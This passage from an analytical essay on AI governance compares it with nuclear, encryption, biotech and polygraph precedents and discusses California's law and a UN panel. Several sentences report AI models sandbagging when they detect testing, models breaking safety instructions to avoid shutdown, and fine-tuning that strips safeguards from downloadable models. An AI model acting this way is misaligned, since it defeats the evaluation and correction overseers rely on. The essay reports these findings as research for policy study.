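The effect of advice on a law is easier to follow in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and instead asked a group of experts to study the subject. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill, while Bengio had supported it. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by companies, independent assessment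 of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It used tobacco and oil companies as examples of what can happen when an industry keeps its knowledge of harm to itself.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written the vetoed bill, was already sponsoring a narrower one on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow the experts' recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Legislators dropped a plan to require independent audits.

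The legislature had passed a stricter bill the year before, so the experts did not raise the question. They supplied the reasons for the new law and much of its content, and they probably affected the decision by defining a version that Newsom could accept. He was receptive, having chosen the experts himself. Without them, California might well have passed some AI safety law eventually, but probably not that year.

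### What scholars have taken from the precedents

Researchers have been looking for lessons in the nuclear cases for about a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do this. They deal with controlling a new technology in its early years, managing rivalry between states, designing international institutions, and regulating safety at home. Their lessons are often warnings. One study found that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, and concluded that rivals would be close behind anyone building a very powerful AI system, so developers can't safely postpone safety work until just before they build one. Another concluded from the Baruch Plan that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.

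Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. It is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about its danger. But Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful in three ways without a close resemblance. It supplies concepts for thinking about strategy, shows what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Showing what has failed is the most valuable of these, because knowing why a policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The third use is weaker, because a precedent for proposing something isn't evidence that it would work. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, so the sample may underrepresent sceptics.

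In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared four technologies and asked which features had shaped their governance.

| | Nuclear technology | The internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
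| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that officials can track, an international nuclear-style system might suit it. If the risks are small, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. Vermeer treats encryption as a cautionary tale, because the US government tried to control software and put national security in conflict with US companies' commercial interests. But AI currently has features of both nuclear technology and encryption. The most advanced models need enormous computing resources, while anyone can download and modify slightly weaker ones.

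Vermeer is more impressed by the biologists of the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow technical agenda. He thinks a pause in AI research would fail without similar agreement. Researchers called for such a pause in 2023, and the industry ignored it.

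Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* gives the biologists less credit. Federal guidelines adopted their recommendations in 1976, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, threatened to ban the research. A local board met twice a week that autumn, heard scientists explain their work to non-specialists, and demanded inspections that the federal guidelines did not require. The resulting rules helped make Cambridge a centre of the biotechnology industry. The article concludes that self-policing by researchers is never enough, that outsiders must share in oversight, and that reviews must be repeated. Both accounts are plausible, because the scientists agreed among themselves at Asilomar but still had to persuade the laboratories' neighbours. In AI, Californian legislators have played a part similar to Cambridge's.

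### Companies hold much of the evidence

Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. This weakens the comparison with the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Eisenhower could grant Killian access to government programmes, but an adviser who wants to examine a company's unreleased model needs the company's consent or a law that requires access.

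It strengthens the comparison with the years before PSAC, when weapons laboratories with a stake in continued testing dominated the technical advice Eisenhower received. The laboratories' change of position in 1995 is less encouraging than it seems. Clinton could win them over because they depended on government money, whereas AI companies answer mainly to investors and customers.

Outside advisers can't easily avoid depending on AI developers for evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them when it describes what AI can do.

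Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that private control makes the nuclear analogy misleading. They count 51 notable models from companies and two from governments in 2023, and say no government has enough of the chips, talent or knowledge to contain the technology. This is a good objection to copying non-proliferation policy but a weaker one to learning from scientific advisers, because the cryptographers of the 1990s also had to deal with private industry. Development of the most advanced models is also more concentrated than a count of all notable models suggests.

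### Experts disagree about the size of the risk

Vermeer found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war, and that there was no consensus on the risk. That lack of consensus makes AI more like the case of 1959, when a split among seismologists left politicians free to choose, and less like ozone or the physical science of climate change, where nearly all the experts gave governments much the same answer.

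The disagreement about AI is in one respect deeper than the one in 1959, when the seismologists at least agreed on which number they needed. Bengio and Salvaggio disagree about whether the main subject should be what AI systems might do or what developers choose to build. More data would not necessarily settle that, so Sarewitz's argument about values is more relevant to AI than it was to ozone.

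The UN panel has handled disagreement by claiming only "broad consensus" and saying that members need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues would prefer it to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. That would probably serve officials better, since a minister can't tell from the current wording whether two members or 15 dissented from a claim.

Nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Klyman and Piliero observe, and sceptics of the analogy stress that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. But governments restricted CFCs without waiting for a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might have a similar effect to the 1988 ozone measurements, though it is easier to dismiss as one company's bad security.

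### Capabilities change faster than assessments

The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 in the three months the panel spent on the report, 3 to 8 in a year, and more than a thousand over a six-year IPCC cycle. The last figure is not a forecast, but a six-year cycle would clearly be too slow. Even the panel's next annual report, which the *Preliminary Report* links to a meeting in May 2027, will describe very different systems from those of July 2026.

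The pace of AI development also weakens the comparison with JASON's work on nuclear testing, which assumed that the government would design no new warheads. AI companies keep introducing new models, so a good test result for one is weak evidence about the next.

The cases include fast advice, such as PSAC's recommendation of a test halt in 1958, and the UN panel's briefs are more like this than like the IPCC's work. The first brief relied heavily on a single event, as the Geneva experts' estimates for underground explosions did, although it also considered wider research. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

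According to Hatz, some critics reject the nuclear analogy because AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz partly agrees, suggesting that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it. This applies most strongly to lessons about particular institutions, since the way a leader treats unwelcome advice probably changes more slowly.

### There is no agreed scale

The seismologists of 1959 disagreed, but they shared units in which negotiators could set a threshold. No comparable unit exists for the danger of an AI system. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and the UN panel lists several problems with them. A model may have memorised the answers during training. The best models now answer about 95 per cent of the questions on one PhD-level science test, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Some models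 can also detect that they are being tested and may do worse on purpose.

That last problem resembles the muffling of nuclear tests in large underground cavities, but physicists could calculate how much a cavity might weaken the seismic signal. Nobody can yet calculate a similar limit on how much of a model's ability might be hidden.

The lack of a scale therefore makes the test ban a weaker model for AI agreements and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of controlling physical inputs more relevant. California's law takes a similar approach by covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hatz cites a study arguing that countries could verify AI treaties about as well as nuclear ones if they focused on chips.

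Klyman and Piliero agree that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, but they expect this to become much less effective once a company has released a model. Copying a model's files is much easier than moving a reactor. There is also no clear line between peaceful and harmful models like the one between fuel for power stations and bomb-grade uranium, since a system that helps design drugs might also help design poisons. They would rather restrict behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their agreement on incidents at sea. This is sensible, but it replaces one analogy with another, and governments would still need evidence that someone had broken the rules.

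### Some claims can be tested

Outsiders can sometimes settle a question about AI by experiment, much as Blaze did with the Clipper chip. The American testing centre did this when it took control of ChatGPT Agent. Researchers have also shown in laboratory tests that some models break their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Klyman and Piliero write that retraining a downloadable model on a little dangerous data cheaply removes its safeguards, and anyone with such a model can check this. Outsiders' ability to run such tests is AI's strongest resemblance to cryptography, and it weakens the comparison with the hydrogen bomb, which only a government could test.

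Such experiments can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it will hold, and the largest claims about AI concern systems that nobody has built. Researchers can show only what is possible with those systems. The 2007 warning about Dual EC had the same limit, which makes it a closer precedent than Blaze's attack. Access is also a constraint. Blaze needed only a sample card, but studying a model's internal workings requires the model itself, which the leading companies rarely release.

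Vermeer suggests that the risks from spreading AI may be larger than those from spreading encryption, which is a reason to doubt the comparison altogether. Publishing Blaze's method did little harm beyond embarrassing the government, but publishing a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon could help people who want to build one. Testers may therefore have to report some findings privately, even though this would put less public pressure on those responsible to fix the problem.

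The history of the lie detector suggests that a good technical case can have little effect on people who have no duty to act on it. American courts required scientific evidence to be generally accepted by scientists and mostly excluded the polygraph, but employers had no such rule. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a congressional research office found limited evidence in 1983 that the polygraph worked, and estimated that more than a million hiring tests a year still took place outside the federal government.
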